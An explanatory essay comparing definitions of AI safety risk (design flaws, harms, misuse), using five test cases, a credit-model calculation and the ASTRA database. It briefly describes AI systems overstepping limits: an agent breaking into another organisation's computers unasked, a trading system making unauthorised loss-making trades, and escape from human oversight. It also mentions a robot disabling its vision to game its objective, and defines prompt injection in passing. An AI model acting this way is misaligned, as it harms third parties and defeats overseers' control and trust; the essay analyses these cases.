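# What counts as an AI safety risk: design flaws, harms and misuse

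## Three ways to define AI risk, and the terms they share

An AI safety risk is, roughly, a danger that comes from building or using artificial intelligence. Researchers, engineers and governments define the term differently, and much of the disagreement is about whether to focus on a danger's cause, its outcome or the intent behind it. *ASTRA* (Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues, 2026), a white paper on AI risk in India, reserves the term for hazards that emerge from flaws in a system's design. *What Is AI Safety?*, by the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), counts as AI safety any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from developing and deploying AI, however the harm comes about. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, groups dangers partly by which actor, if any, has bad intent, and one of its two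 main concerns is people who deliberately use AI to do harm.

These approaches define AI risk by design flaws, by harms and by misuse. Many events count as AI risks under all three definitions. If a swindler gets a poorly protected chatbot to write letters that trick a pensioner out of their savings, there is a flaw, a harm and a bad intention. The definitions give different results when one of those elements is missing or hard to locate.

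### Five cases

Five cases of that kind serve as tests. Cases A to D adapt examples that Aggarwal and colleagues discuss.

- Case A: A lender uses a credit model that learned from the records of salaried city customers. The model treats the seasonal income of rural borrowers as erratic and rejects many who would have repaid.
- Case B: A user feeds a photograph of a classmate to an image generator and makes a sexual deepfake, a realistic fake picture.
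- Case C: An autonomous weapon, one that attacks without a human steering it, hits the target that its operators ordered it to hit.
- Case D: Companies across an industry automate the same work with AI. The systems do the work well, and the jobs disappear.
- Case E: Someone gives a harmless task to an AI agent, a program that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps. On the way to finishing it, the agent breaks into another organisation's computer system, which nobody had asked it to do.

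### Harm, hazard and risk

Most of the vocabulary for arguing about such cases comes from safety engineering, which defined its terms for boilers, toys and aircraft long before anyone applied them to AI. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), usually known as Guide 51 and written for people who draft product standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. It defines a hazard as a potential source of harm. The American military standard MIL-STD-882E, quoted in SEBoK's *System Safety*, similarly defines a hazard as a real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap.

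A wet floor in a hospital corridor is a hazard. When a patient walks along the corridor, they are exposed to the hazard, which creates a hazardous situation. If the patient slips and breaks a wrist, the slip is a hazardous event and the broken wrist is the harm. Guide 51 defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, so a wet floor in a locked cellar is the same sort of hazard but carries almost no risk.

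Harm is the first term whose usual definition fits AI poorly. A rejected loan application, for example, doesn't directly injure anyone's health or damage property. Aggarwal and colleagues therefore speak of infringements of fundamental rights and breaches of statutory duties. *Toward a Safety Science in Artificial Intelligence* (Einarsson, Azzo and Hammond) includes the financial loss of workers whom AI replaces. In debates about AI, harm thus generally means a setback to someone's life, health, property, rights or interests, though there is disagreement about how to measure such setbacks. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025) describes a resulting split in the meaning of "safety" between older engineering standards, which limit it to physical injury and damage to health, property or the environment, and much recent writing on AI, which extends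 it to discrimination and misinformation.

### A small calculation

Some invented figures for case A show how the same hazard can carry very different risks. Suppose the credit model wrongly rejects one in five reliable borrowers whose income is seasonal, and each wrongful rejection costs the borrower 10,000 rupees in lost earnings. This tendency is the hazard, and it is the same wherever a bank installs the software, but the number of people exposed to it varies. Reliable seasonal earners make up 1% of applicants at a city branch and 60% at a rural branch. At a second rural branch with the same mix of applicants, a loan officer rereads the rejections and corrects three out of four of the wrongful ones.

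| Branch | Share of applicants exposed | Share of those wrongly rejected | Share of errors left standing | Probability of harm | Risk per applicant (probability × 10,000 rupees) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 0.01 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.002 | 20 rupees |
| Rural | 0.60 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.12 | 1,200 rupees |
| Rural, with review | 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 300 rupees |

The same model poses sixty times as much risk at the rural branch as in the city. The loan officer then reduces that risk by three quarters, with no change to the software. The columns follow Guide 51, in which the probability of harm depends on exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm.

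*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) uses a related formula, Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability, where the multiplication signs mean only that the factors interact. For example, a driver can reduce risk by going slower (less hazard), choosing less dangerous roads (less exposure) or wearing a seatbelt (less vulnerability).

But multiplying probability by severity can give the same value to risks that few people would regard as the same. A 12% chance of losing 10,000 rupees and a 12-in-10,000 chance of losing a million both come to 1,200 rupees. Guide 51 refers to a "combination" of probability and severity without specifying how to combine them, whereas Aggarwal and colleagues multiply them.

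Motor insurers can use records of past accidents to estimate the probability of harm. Aggarwal and colleagues point out that AI failures have no comparable record, so analysts can classify the possible harms and assess their severity but often cannot estimate their probability. One alternative is to assign each hazard to a broad probability band. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) gives the example of a language model whose text carries a bias that disproportionately harms or benefits particular groups. It rates the severity of this hazard as "critical", which covers injury to several people or consequential errors affecting many, and its likelihood as "occasional", which covers probabilities from one in a thousand to one in ten. The hundredfold range suggests how limited the evidence is.

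Perhaps because probabilities are so scarce, many writers on AI say "risk" when they mean a hazard. Khlaaf complains that the AI literature uses "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably. *ASTRA*, for example, defines AI safety risks as a class of hazards a few lines after giving the formula of likelihood times severity. People can make the same mistake when they interpret tests of what a model can do. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, insist that a model's capabilities are sources of risk, not risks themselves. A high score on a hacking test shows that a hazard exists. To assess the risk, an analyst has to lay out the steps that could lead from that hazard to harm (who would use the model, against which target, with what chance of success) and then estimate how likely and how damaging the whole sequence is.

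The meaning of "threat" also varies. Hendrycks and Mazeika define it as a hazard with an intent to exploit a weakness, which implies an adversary. Researchers who study whether AI systems pursue the goals their developers intended use "threat model" even when there is no human adversary. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers can argue that a system is safe enough, equates that usage with Guide 51's "hazardous event".

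Outside safety engineering, financiers use "risk" for uncertainty about returns, and ISO 31000, a general standard for managing organisations, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which can be good or bad. In case A, a bank that follows ISO 31000 might record the chance of a lawsuit or of losing good customers to a rival, whereas under Guide 51 it would record the borrower's loss. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) takes the overall structure of its analysis from ISO 31000 but gives priority to Guide 51 for its content, because the main objective of safety is to protect people.

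Guide 51 defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so something can be safe and still carry risk. What is tolerable depends on the current values of society. The 300 rupees per applicant that remain after the loan officer's review are a residual risk, and no calculation can settle whether people ought to accept it. People also disagree about which comparison to use when judging whether an AI system is safe. Einarsson and colleagues list several possibilities: a system might be safe if it harms nobody, if it does more good than harm, if it does less harm than whatever it replaced, or if it merely has the potential to do less harm in the future. A credit model that rejects fewer reliable farmers than the old loan officers did would meet some of these definitions but not others.

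### Fault and failure

People discussing the cause of a harm often use the words "fault" and "failure", which have narrower meanings in engineering than in everyday speech. Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online dictionary, defines a failure as the loss of the ability to perform as required, which is an event. Its entry *fault* (2015) defines a fault as an inability to perform as required because of something internal, which is a state. When a light bulb burns out, the burning out is the failure, and the bulb has a fault from then on.

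In software the order tends to be reversed. Khlaaf, following an international software vocabulary, starts with an error, such as a programmer's mistake, which appears in the program as a fault. The failure comes later, when the program encounters the fault and can no longer perform its function within the specified limits. IEC 61508, a standard for safety-related electronic systems, defines failure more broadly. Under its definition, which the OPC Foundation reproduces in its reference documents, a unit also fails when it operates in any way other than as required.

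All of these definitions rely on the word "required", so how they apply depends heavily on who wrote the requirement. Suppose the lender in case A asked only for a model that predicts repayment accurately across its existing customers, and the model does so. One engineer could report no fault because the model performs as required. Another could reply that the requirement was the problem. Her reply would fit the dictionary entry for "fault", which names specification and design among the stages at which a deficiency can arise. It would also fit the term "design flaw", which means a defect in a system's data, objective, architecture or safeguards that was present before anyone used the system.

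Writers on AI sometimes use "failure" even more broadly. Gao and colleagues apply it to unintended, incorrect or unsafe behaviour by an AI component that results in immediate technical harm. They include weaknesses that malicious people exploit, so an attack can count as a failure of the system under attack.

### Intended purpose and misuse

The intended purpose of a system is the use for which its provider designed and described it. Guide 51 has a nearly equivalent term, intended use. When a product comes without instructions, generally understood patterns of use determine its intended use. Designers have to consider both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour.

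Misuse in that sense does not require malice. Guide 51 mentions children, elderly people and people with disabilities among the users whose behaviour a designer should predict, and a toddler who chews a toy is misusing it in this sense. So is a patient who asks a general chatbot, sold as a writing aid, how many tablets to take. Shah and colleagues instead define misuse as a user intentionally instructing an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent. The misuse-based definition of AI risk relies on this second sense. A deliberate act can also be foreseeable, and case B is deliberate whether or not the maker of the image generator foresaw it.

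To identify either kind of misuse, someone must be able to state what the system is for. That is easy for a toaster and fairly easy for a credit model, but hard for a general-purpose model, which people use to write code, draft letters and look for medical advice. Ziosi and colleagues call the frameworks for anticipating misuse immature, particularly because what such a model can do varies with its instructions, the tools it can use and the other systems around it. They add that most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios. Khlaaf had already argued that, without defined operating conditions, evaluating the safety of a general model becomes intractable because it has too many applications, each with its own risks.

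Some harm involves no misuse in either sense. Writers on AI use "accident" for harmful behaviour that neither the designer nor the user intended, "misalignment" for a system's pursuit of ends that its developers did not intend, and "structural risk" for danger that arises from how AI changes the incentives and relations among many actors. Shah and colleagues narrow misalignment to harm that the system causes "knowingly", a word they admit they use broadly. They count a harm as structural if changing one person's behaviour, or one system's alignment or safety controls, would not have prevented it.

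### Whom the label calls on

How people label a risk affects whom they ask to act and what evidence they look for. A school that regards the deepfake in case B purely as a pupil's offence will look for evidence of who made the picture and deal with that pupil. A regulator may also regard the deepfake as a defect in the image generator, in which case it will write to the company that built the generator and look for evidence of what the generator would have blocked.

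The effect is larger in case D because the label can remove a problem from a developer's responsibilities altogether. Aggarwal and colleagues place labour market disruption beyond the technical scope of their white paper because they say technical iteration alone cannot solve it, although they rank such problems among the gravest that AI poses and list unemployment in their catalogue of risks. Shah and colleagues similarly leave out structural risks because addressing them often takes new norms or institutions, which an AI developer is poorly placed to supply. Someone else then has to address these problems, but neither paper can assign them to anyone. Laws and incident databases set their own boundaries for what counts as an AI risk.

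Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that the boundaries of a discipline also influence what its members read, whom they work with, which lines of work they take seriously, and whom the public and politicians treat as experts. Researchers on biased lending could say a good deal about case A, but they often find that others treat their subject as marginal to AI safety or outside it. A government that shares this view has little reason to invite them to a hearing on AI safety.

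## Risk as a flaw in the design

In February 2026, researchers at Ashoka University in India, working with the EkStep Foundation, published *ASTRA* and an accompanying database of AI risks. The database covers India's digital public goods, the shared systems behind services such as identity checks and payments. To decide which concerns about AI belonged in the database, the researchers defined a safety risk as a hazard that arises from a design flaw and causes a system "to deviate from its intended functional parameters".

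A safety risk in this sense requires both a flaw in the design and a departure from the system's intended function. Aggarwal and colleagues argue that when a system in use hurts someone, the conditions that caused the harm have probably existed since the architectural phase.

Aggarwal and colleagues also offer the remediability heuristic as a practical way of applying their definition. Under this heuristic, a risk is a safety risk if deploying a new version of the AI could conceivably mitigate it. The heuristic is for laypeople, who may be unable to trace a failure to its cause but can ask whether an update might help. It doesn't always lead to the same classification as the definition.

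### What the definition includes and leaves out

Bias from skewed training data is the standard example of a safety risk in *ASTRA*. The credit model in case A was flawed before any farmer applied for a loan. Training it on more representative records is the obvious remedy.

Aggarwal and colleagues include deepfakes, although the harm occurs only when a user decides to make one. They trace the root cause to a design that lacked guardrails, the safeguards that stop a model from producing certain outputs.

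They exclude several other kinds of harm. They classify destroying the infrastructure a system runs on as an operational risk, because the cause lies outside the design. They also exclude the calculated use of autonomous weapons in war, because the weapons perform exactly as designed. They place job losses, digital addiction and the decline of people's mental skills in a separate category, systemic risks, which they describe as ill-defined.

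### Building the database

Aggarwal and colleagues built the database from the bottom up, starting with reported cases and deriving the categories from them. They followed seven steps:

1. They reviewed writing on AI safety, particularly about India. Basotia and J, in *Developing AI Safety Benchmarks and Databases in the Indian Context*, a project page by two of the contributors, mention academic literature, policy reports and investigative journalism.
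2. They looked for the domains in which risks came up most often, which gave them financial lending, education, law, agriculture and healthcare.
3. They listed the documented cases in each domain.
4. They classified each case as a safety risk or as some other risk around AI, going through several rounds of discussion until they agreed on whether the root cause was a flaw in the design or system.
5. They grouped the safety risks into categories and sub-categories.
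6. They recorded when each risk arises (development, deployment or use), who is responsible for it, and whether the harm is intentional.
7. They merged the results from the separate domains into a single scheme.

The scheme has 37 classes of risk, and the first version of the database covers education and lending. In one entry, a lender's system infers from a woman's spending that she may be pregnant and marks her as a higher risk. In another, bank chatbots invent loan terms and leave customers to pay unexpected penalties.

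Working from local cases helped the researchers find risks that a general list might omit. They point out that Western taxonomies have no entry for caste bias. Privacy needs can also differ in India, where many people use initials to hide the caste that a full name would reveal.

The fourth step depends most on the definition, and it required judgement. A newspaper report that a lending system rejected rural applicants doesn't usually establish whether the cause was the training data, the bank's instructions or a policy the bank would have followed without AI.

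### Accidents, root causes and unexpected behaviour

The idea that safety problems come from poor design is at least a decade old in machine learning. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of real-world AI systems. It classified these problems by "where in the process things went wrong".

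A designer might choose the wrong objective function, the formula that scores a system's behaviour and so determines what it learns to do. The designer might know the right objective but be unable to check the system's behaviour against it often enough, perhaps because each check takes a person's time. Even with the right objective, a system can behave badly because its training data were poor or because it tried something dangerous while learning. Amodei and colleagues illustrate these problems with an imaginary cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster, switch off its vision so that it sees no mess, or put a wet mop into an electrical socket as an experiment.

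Aggarwal and colleagues cite this work as directly related to their own, broader definition. Amodei and colleagues treated fairness, privacy and security as worthwhile subjects separate from accidents. The mechanism in case A would still fit their list, which includes systems that make bad decisions on inputs unlike their training data. A malicious deepfake would not be an accident in their sense, because the user intends harm.

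Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2023), in *AI Hazard Management*, turned a similar idea into a procedure for industry. They define AI hazards as the underlying causes of a system's inability to uphold its intended functionality, which is narrower than Guide 51's sense of "hazard". They adapted this definition from standards for road vehicles, including one that defines a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by a component's malfunction. In one example, a driving system detects light-skinned pedestrians more reliably than dark-skinned ones. The risk is that the car fails to detect someone. The hazards behind it could include biased training data, a badly chosen objective, or performance measures that hide the difference between groups.

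*Building Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues at the software company Red Hat, 2024) defines a safety hazard as "unexpected model behavior that is outside of the defined intent and scope" of the model's design. It proposes that developers handle these hazards much as the software industry handles security holes, with a standard way to report them, a tracking number for each one and a public record.

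All of these definitions compare a system's behaviour with an intention, but they differ in where the intention comes from. Amodei and colleagues refer to the objective the designer had in mind, which may never have been written down. Schnitzer and colleagues tie the intention to the application and allow it to include social requirements, so the intended functionality of a CV-screening program can include treating men and women equally. Sidhpurwala and colleagues rely on the model card, a document in which the developer describes a model and its uses.

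A written statement is easier to check than a designer's thoughts, but it gives the developer a lot of power over what counts as a flaw. Sidhpurwala and colleagues give this sample scope statement: "This is an LLM with no protections; prompt injections are out of scope." Prompt injection means inserting instructions that override a model's original ones. If someone reported such an attack on this model, the developer would probably close the report as invalid. The disclaimer would not help anyone the attack harmed. Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose a neutral panel for disputed reports, but the panel would still have to judge them against the model card.

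### Why software engineers blame the design

Engineers had a reason to trace software failures to design long before machine learning became common. Hardware wears out. A relay may work for years and then fail at an unpredictable moment, and replacing it with an identical relay fixes the machine. Someone who has watched thousands of relays can estimate how often they fail.

Software doesn't wear out. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016) concludes that all software faults are systematic, meaning they come from mistakes in things such as specification and design, so methods that cover only random failures can't establish a program's reliability. Khlaaf gives the example of two parts of a program that wrongly access the same variable at the same time. Reinstalling the program would also reinstall the mistake. IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure* notes that engineers can reproduce a systematic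 failure by deliberately recreating the conditions that led to it, and that maintenance without modification usually leaves the cause in place.

*Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (2021) extends this reasoning to AI. It classifies biased datasets and fragile models as systematic errors, like ordinary software bugs, because they result from an imperfect design process. If that is right, a hospital can't fix a biased diagnostic model by restarting it or buying a second copy, because the bias will remain until someone changes what causes it.

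Electropedia (2014) defines a *systematic failure* as a failure with a definite cause that people can eliminate only by modifying the design, the manufacturing process, operational procedures, documentation or other relevant factors. The loan officer who rereads the credit model's rejections reduces the risk by changing an operational procedure, not the AI. So the engineering principle is a reason to look for a definite cause, but not evidence that the cause or the remedy always lies in the software's design.

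Machine learning also makes it harder to know whether changing a design will remove a fault. A programmer who corrects a faulty line of code can often say in advance what the correction will do. As Khlaaf points out, the design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns but not what it will learn. After retraining the credit model, its developers would have to test whether it had stopped penalising seasonal income and whether it had developed a new fault. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) argues that current software design standards do not apply to software based on machine learning.

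Some flaws remain even in carefully designed systems. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) accepts that some systematic faults remain in practice, and describes estimating how likely they are to become active during operation. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) takes a similar approach to an image detector in an emergency braking system. The detector is deterministic, so the same image always produces the same response. But nobody knows which images the car will encounter, so the analysis treats missed detections as random events with a fixed probability. The size of the risk therefore depends on the conditions in which the system operates, even when the flaw lies entirely in the design.

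### The case for looking at design

The design-flaw definition is attractive mainly because it helps people decide what to do next. Once a team has traced a harm to a flaw, it can ask who can change the flawed part, what they should change and how to check that the change worked.

Schnitzer and colleagues list 24 hazards and classify each by when it arises, what kind of method can treat it, and whether it belongs to the AI system or to the wider application around it. Knowing where a hazard belongs helps to assign it an owner. A developer is mainly responsible for a hazard in the AI system, while one that affects the whole application needs a broader group that includes experts in the application's field.

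The team applied the procedure to a neural network that detects a type of electrical fault that can start wildfires. They concluded that discriminatory data bias was irrelevant, because the network had learned only from measurements of voltage and current, but that sensitivity to noisy measurements was relevant. To test for this sensitivity, they would run the network on deliberately distorted data and set a limit on how far its performance could fall. If it fell further, they would retrain the network on distorted examples and repeat the test. They would also check its general performance, since making a model more robust can make it less accurate overall. If no treatment reduced a hazard enough, the developer would be told to add other safeguards.

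Schnitzer and colleagues simulated the process by interviewing the project's lead data scientist and domain expert for four hours in total. The simulation shows that the steps make sense for a real product, but not that they prevent harm.

Developers can test for social harms too. Basotia and J describe a set of about 21,000 questions and answers, based on Indian classrooms, for measuring bias about caste, religion and language in large language models. Some questions leave out the information needed to answer them, so researchers can see whether a model responds that it can't tell or gives a stereotyped answer. They report that answers matched stereotypes about caste and religion particularly strongly when the task called for explicit reasoning. A developer could run the same questions on the next version of a model to see whether the results improve.

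Another advantage is that a developer can find a flaw without knowing how often it will cause harm, which is useful when the probabilities are hard to estimate. The lender can see that its training data contain hardly any farmers, even if it has no record of past injustices.

The heuristic makes the definition easier to use. A village official who sees a welfare chatbot misunderstand a local dialect can suspect that a better version would understand it, without seeing the code or having a theory of what counts as harm. She can report the problem to the chatbot's supplier and expect them to address it.

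The heuristic may be less useful for identifying that supplier. At the launch session, according to a transcript in Digital Watch's *Building Trustworthy AI Foundations and Practical Pathways* (2026), a presenter discussed a farmer whose AI app won't load because of a poor internet connection. He said this was the job of those who deployed the app in India, not of the company that made the underlying model. "A new version of the AI" therefore has to include a new version of the app built around a model, and the official may have to find out which of several organisations can provide it.

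### The definition and the heuristic in the five cases

The definition and the heuristic classify ordinary defects the same way, but they give different results when a system does what its makers wanted, or when nobody has settled what the makers wanted.

| Case | Does the definition make it a safety risk? | Does the heuristic? |
|---|---|---|
| A: credit model rejects rural borrowers | Yes, if the model's function is to judge all applicants fairly | Yes: train it on rural records |
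| B: user makes a sexual deepfake | Only if blocking such images is part of the generator's function | Yes: add safeguards |
| C: weapon hits the target it was ordered to hit | No: it works as designed | Yes, if taken literally: constrain the weapon |
| D: automation eliminates jobs | No: the systems work well | Possibly: a version that needs more human staff would save some jobs |
| E: agent breaks into another organisation's computers | Yes, if staying out of them is part of its intended function | Yes: restrict what the agent can do |

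In Case A, if the lender asked only for accuracy across its existing customers, the model hasn't deviated from its intended function. Aggarwal and colleagues have a good reply for public systems. They say that risk in India should include failure to achieve public-interest objectives, and give the example of an agricultural tool that helps large farms while poor connectivity leaves smallholders behind. If serving smallholders is part of the tool's purpose, leaving them out is a deviation, but a private lender may have no such purpose.

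In case B, the image generator followed the user's instructions. Whether it malfunctioned depends on whether its function was to produce any requested picture or any except certain abusive ones. Sidhpurwala and colleagues give a sample statement of intent in which the developer promises images "safe for work, safe for children, and free of demographic bias". A sexual deepfake from a generator covered by that statement would clearly deviate from it. If the developer had promised nothing, the definition alone wouldn't settle whether the generator had malfunctioned. Someone would first have to argue that a responsible developer ought to have included a safeguard against such images, which is the central point in disputes over deepfakes.

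*ASTRA* treats missing guardrails as the root cause of malicious deepfakes in its definition, but its causal scheme names the end user as the entity responsible when someone generates one. Both can be true if the user is responsible for the act and the developer for the missing safeguard. The database would then need to record both parties, because an entry that listed only the end user would leave out the design flaw that led to the case being included.

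Case C is the clearest disagreement. Aggarwal and colleagues exclude the weapon because it works as designed. Yet a more constrained version could conceivably reduce the harm, for example by firing only after a second human confirms. Aggarwal and colleagues could reply that a new version has to preserve the system's purpose. A weapon that spares its target no longer serves its purpose, whereas an image generator that blocks sexual deepfakes can still produce other images.

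This reply separates cases B and C, but it would let a developer escape the AI safety label by building something worse. Suppose a developer sells an app whose only function is to make sexual fakes of real people. The app works as designed, and no version of it could refuse these requests and still serve its purpose. It would therefore fall outside AI safety, like the weapon, even though a general image generator that produced the same picture because of poor safeguards would fall inside.

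Khlaaf rejects the comparison with intent for a related reason. She argues that system safety engineering has to address harm that arises from the intent itself as well as from failures to achieve it. In one of her examples, the designers want a self-driving car to move into the right lane before a turn. The car could do this perfectly and still cause a crash, so a separate safety requirement forbids it from entering the lane if this would force another road user to brake, accelerate or swerve too sharply.

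### What "conceivably" rules out

The heuristic's results depend heavily on the word "conceivably", which excludes very little if taken literally. A chatbot that refuses every request will never insult anyone, invent a loan term or explain how to make a poison. A credit system that passes every application to a loan officer will never wrongly reject a farmer. Aggarwal and colleagues give the destruction of infrastructure as their example of a risk that does not count, but even that would do less damage to a version of the system that could run on a user's phone.

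One reasonable objection is that a chatbot that refuses everything isn't a serious new version, and the authors seem to agree. According to Digital Watch, a presenter at the launch warned that very strong mitigation can make a system less useful and that this would not be a good measure. The authors also consider failing to deliver a public benefit a risk in itself, and a welfare chatbot that answers nobody would fail in its purpose. The heuristic could therefore require a new version to reduce the risk while still doing the job reasonably well.

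That would improve the heuristic but make it harder for a layperson to apply. A user can easily imagine a better chatbot, but deciding whether developers could build it, and how much usefulness they should sacrifice for it, takes expertise and a view about whose interests matter most. Article 9(3) of the European Union's AI Act, which limits providers' risk-management duties to certain risks, also uses the word "reasonably" and requires a similar judgement.

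A design flaw can be an AI safety risk even if developers don't yet know how to fix it. If a known fix were required, a risk would stop counting whenever researchers were stuck and count again when they made progress, and some of the most serious problems would be among the first excluded.

*ASTRA* is also inconsistent about how much a new version has to achieve. The heuristic requires only that it mitigate the risk, but the next sentence refers to a better architecture or training regime that can "eliminate the harm", and the passage on systemic risks excludes problems that technical iteration alone cannot "solve". Retraining might reduce bias in the credit model without eliminating it, given the limits on what better data can do. Similarly, introducing automation more slowly, or designing software that keeps a human in each job, might soften the unemployment in case D without solving it.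 If mitigation is enough to include bias, *ASTRA* needs another reason to exclude unemployment.

The number of companies involved seems a better basis for the exclusion than the claim that no technical change could help. If one firm released a version that required more staff, its customers might buy a rival's product. A lender, however, can retrain its own credit model and reduce the harm to its applicants.

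### Unemployment and power cuts in the database

The scheme behind the database includes several risks that the definition appears to exclude. One class covers inequality and unemployment, such as AI tools threatening repetitive jobs in information technology. Others cover the concentration of power among the few companies that control advanced computing, and infrastructure failure, including power cuts that stop a lesson on a classroom's smart board.

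Aggarwal and colleagues explain fairly well why trouble caused by a power cut can count as a design flaw. Their scheme covers risks that arise when designers assume good infrastructure in places that lack it. Power cuts in a rural school are frequent and predictable, so the flaw is the assumption that the power will stay on. Software that saved its place in the lesson could resume when the electricity came back. Another entry concerns tablets that run an old version of Android and can't install a learning app made for a newer one, which a developer could also fix. It is much harder to blame the app's design when a bomb destroys a data centre.

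It is hard to say where design flaws end, because most outside events can be redescribed as something the designer should have planned for. Guide 51's idea of reasonably foreseeable misuse suggests a limit, since it requires designers to plan only for users' behaviour that is readily predictable. The same limit could apply to the conditions in which a system has to work.

The paper's treatment of unemployment is harder to defend. One possible defence is that the database covers documented local effects and leaves out large-scale predictions. The paper's list of exclusions supports this reading. It excludes "economy-wide" labour displacement, which no one can yet verify from present deployments, and makes an exception for concentrations of power that lead to an observable incident in a specific Indian system. The database also mentions artists in Bengaluru who report fewer projects and lower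 fees, which is more concrete than a forecast.

But evidence that a harm has happened isn't evidence of a design flaw. An image generator that takes work from an illustrator because it draws well is still performing its intended function, even if the illustrator's loss is well documented. The entry on computing power cites a report that raises concerns about who controls the infrastructure, but it doesn't describe an incident.

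The authors could instead reply that unemployment belongs to a separate branch of the scheme, for risks that often need changes in governance and regulation. But this reply conflicts with their method. The fourth step was meant to separate safety risks from other risks, and the fifth built the categories from the safety risks alone. At the launch, a presenter said the team had struggled most with dividing the risks into their two main groups.

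Perhaps the simplest solution is to keep these entries and label them as risks around AI that don't come from design flaws. The team already made that distinction in the fourth step, and a regulator would probably find it useful to see both kinds together. The database would be broader than the definition, but this would be harmless as long as nobody took the number of classes as a count of design flaws.

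### Loss of human oversight

Aggarwal and colleagues also set aside the risks that AI systems might improve themselves and escape human oversight, or might seize vital resources in single-minded pursuit of a badly specified objective. They call these risks speculative in India's current circumstances and say the evidence about the country's digital public goods does not cover them.

That is a reasonable limit for a database of documented cases, but it doesn't follow from the definition. A misspecified objective is a standard design flaw. Amodei and colleagues list it first, and point out that maximising the wrong objective can lead to harm even with perfect learning and unlimited data. They preferred ordinary examples to arguments about superintelligent machines because they thought such examples made the discussion more precise. Their robot knocks over the vase because its objective rewards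 a clean floor and gives no weight to anything else in the room. The agent in case E may break into another organisation's computers for much the same reason.

At the launch session, a presenter gave the example of an unnamed trading firm whose AI system did well at first and then, while nobody was monitoring it properly, made a large volume of heavily loss-making trades without the firm's consent. According to Digital Watch, he called this a typical example of "power seeking", though the few details he gave would fit an ordinary malfunction just as well. He counted it among the database's frontier risks. Within months, AI companies were reporting agents that had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

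The heuristic fits such cases less well than the definition does, because it assumes that developers can replace a faulty system with a better one. This assumption is already a problem for the publicly downloadable models that Sidhpurwala and colleagues discuss, since a developer can publish a corrected version but can't make everyone delete the old one. If a system had escaped its operators' control, they might know exactly which flaw in its objective was responsible and still be unable to install a fix.

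## Risk as harm, whatever its cause

The harm-based definition counts any risk of harm from developing or deploying AI as a safety risk. It doesn't matter whether the system has a design flaw, whether anyone can install a fix, or whether the user meant well. A regulator who uses this definition can treat a deepfake or a biased lending decision as a safety problem without establishing what the system was supposed to do.

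Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend this view at length. Their Safety Conception defines a field of research by its aim of reducing harm from AI, and the definition of risk follows from that definition of the field.

A project can count as AI safety work whatever type of harm it addresses. Work on biased lending qualifies just as work on stopping terrorists from using AI does. The definition covers developing AI as well as deploying it, so it includes harm that happens before anyone uses a system, such as harm to the workers who process training data.

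### What holds the field together

Harding and Kirk-Giannini think many researchers would accept the Safety Conception if asked, but that in practice the field often uses a narrower concept. They mainly ask which concept of AI safety would be best to have, an approach philosophers call conceptual engineering. They judge each candidate by whether it explains why the field's standard research programmes belong together and whether it helps reduce the harm that AI causes.

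The paper compares the Safety Conception with two rivals. Under the Catastrophic Conception, AI safety deals only or mainly with catastrophic risks from future systems. Under the Engineering Conception, work counts as AI safety to the extent that it applies the methods of safety engineering, such as identifying hazards and analysing how likely they are to cause harm.

The argument for the first purpose starts from the variety of work in AI safety. Some philosophers ask whether intelligent agents in general would have reasons to seek power, while some engineers build detectors for inputs that a system wasn't designed to handle. These projects have little in common except that both aim to prevent harm from AI.

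The Catastrophic Conception explains this grouping badly, because most technical work consists of experiments on existing models and could reduce small harms as well as large ones. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text they learned from. A field that studied only the bomb-making instructions would miss the shared cause. The Engineering Conception fits the technical work but not the philosophers' question about power, which doesn't lend itself to engineering methods.

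They conclude from these comparisons that any narrower concept would risk losing important connections between research programmes. A broader concept would include projects that don't aim to reduce harm, and they find it hard to see what would unify those projects.

But they never test the design-flaw definition as a rival. They quote Amodei and colleagues' definition of accidents, which refers to harmful behaviour from "poor design", as evidence that researchers already accept something like the Safety Conception. That definition is much narrower than theirs, and it would still group hate speech with bomb-making instructions, since both can come from unfiltered training data. It would separate a weapon that malfunctions from one that works, but the two probably need different explanations anyway. So it isn't clear that every narrower definition serves the first purpose less well.

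### Three imagined research communities

For the second purpose, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three ways of organising AI safety research:

- In the Safe Scenario, the community prioritises projects by how much they should reduce harm from AI, and politicians consult experts according to what they know about reducing it.
- In the Catastrophic Scenario, the community and the politicians do the same, but only for catastrophic harm from future systems.
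- In the Engineering Scenario, they consider all harm from AI, but only projects that use engineering methods and only experts who are engineers.

They expect the Safe Scenario to reduce harm most, because the other two automatically give low priority to some projects that could help. They also worry that under the Catastrophic Scenario, researchers would have to argue that each result will carry over to future systems before it counted as safety work, even though ideas are much easier to test on existing systems. People who already believe in the Catastrophic Conception are the most likely to make that argument, so others would tend to get shut out. Another worry is that companies could talk about the safety of future systems while resisting regulation of the ones they sell.

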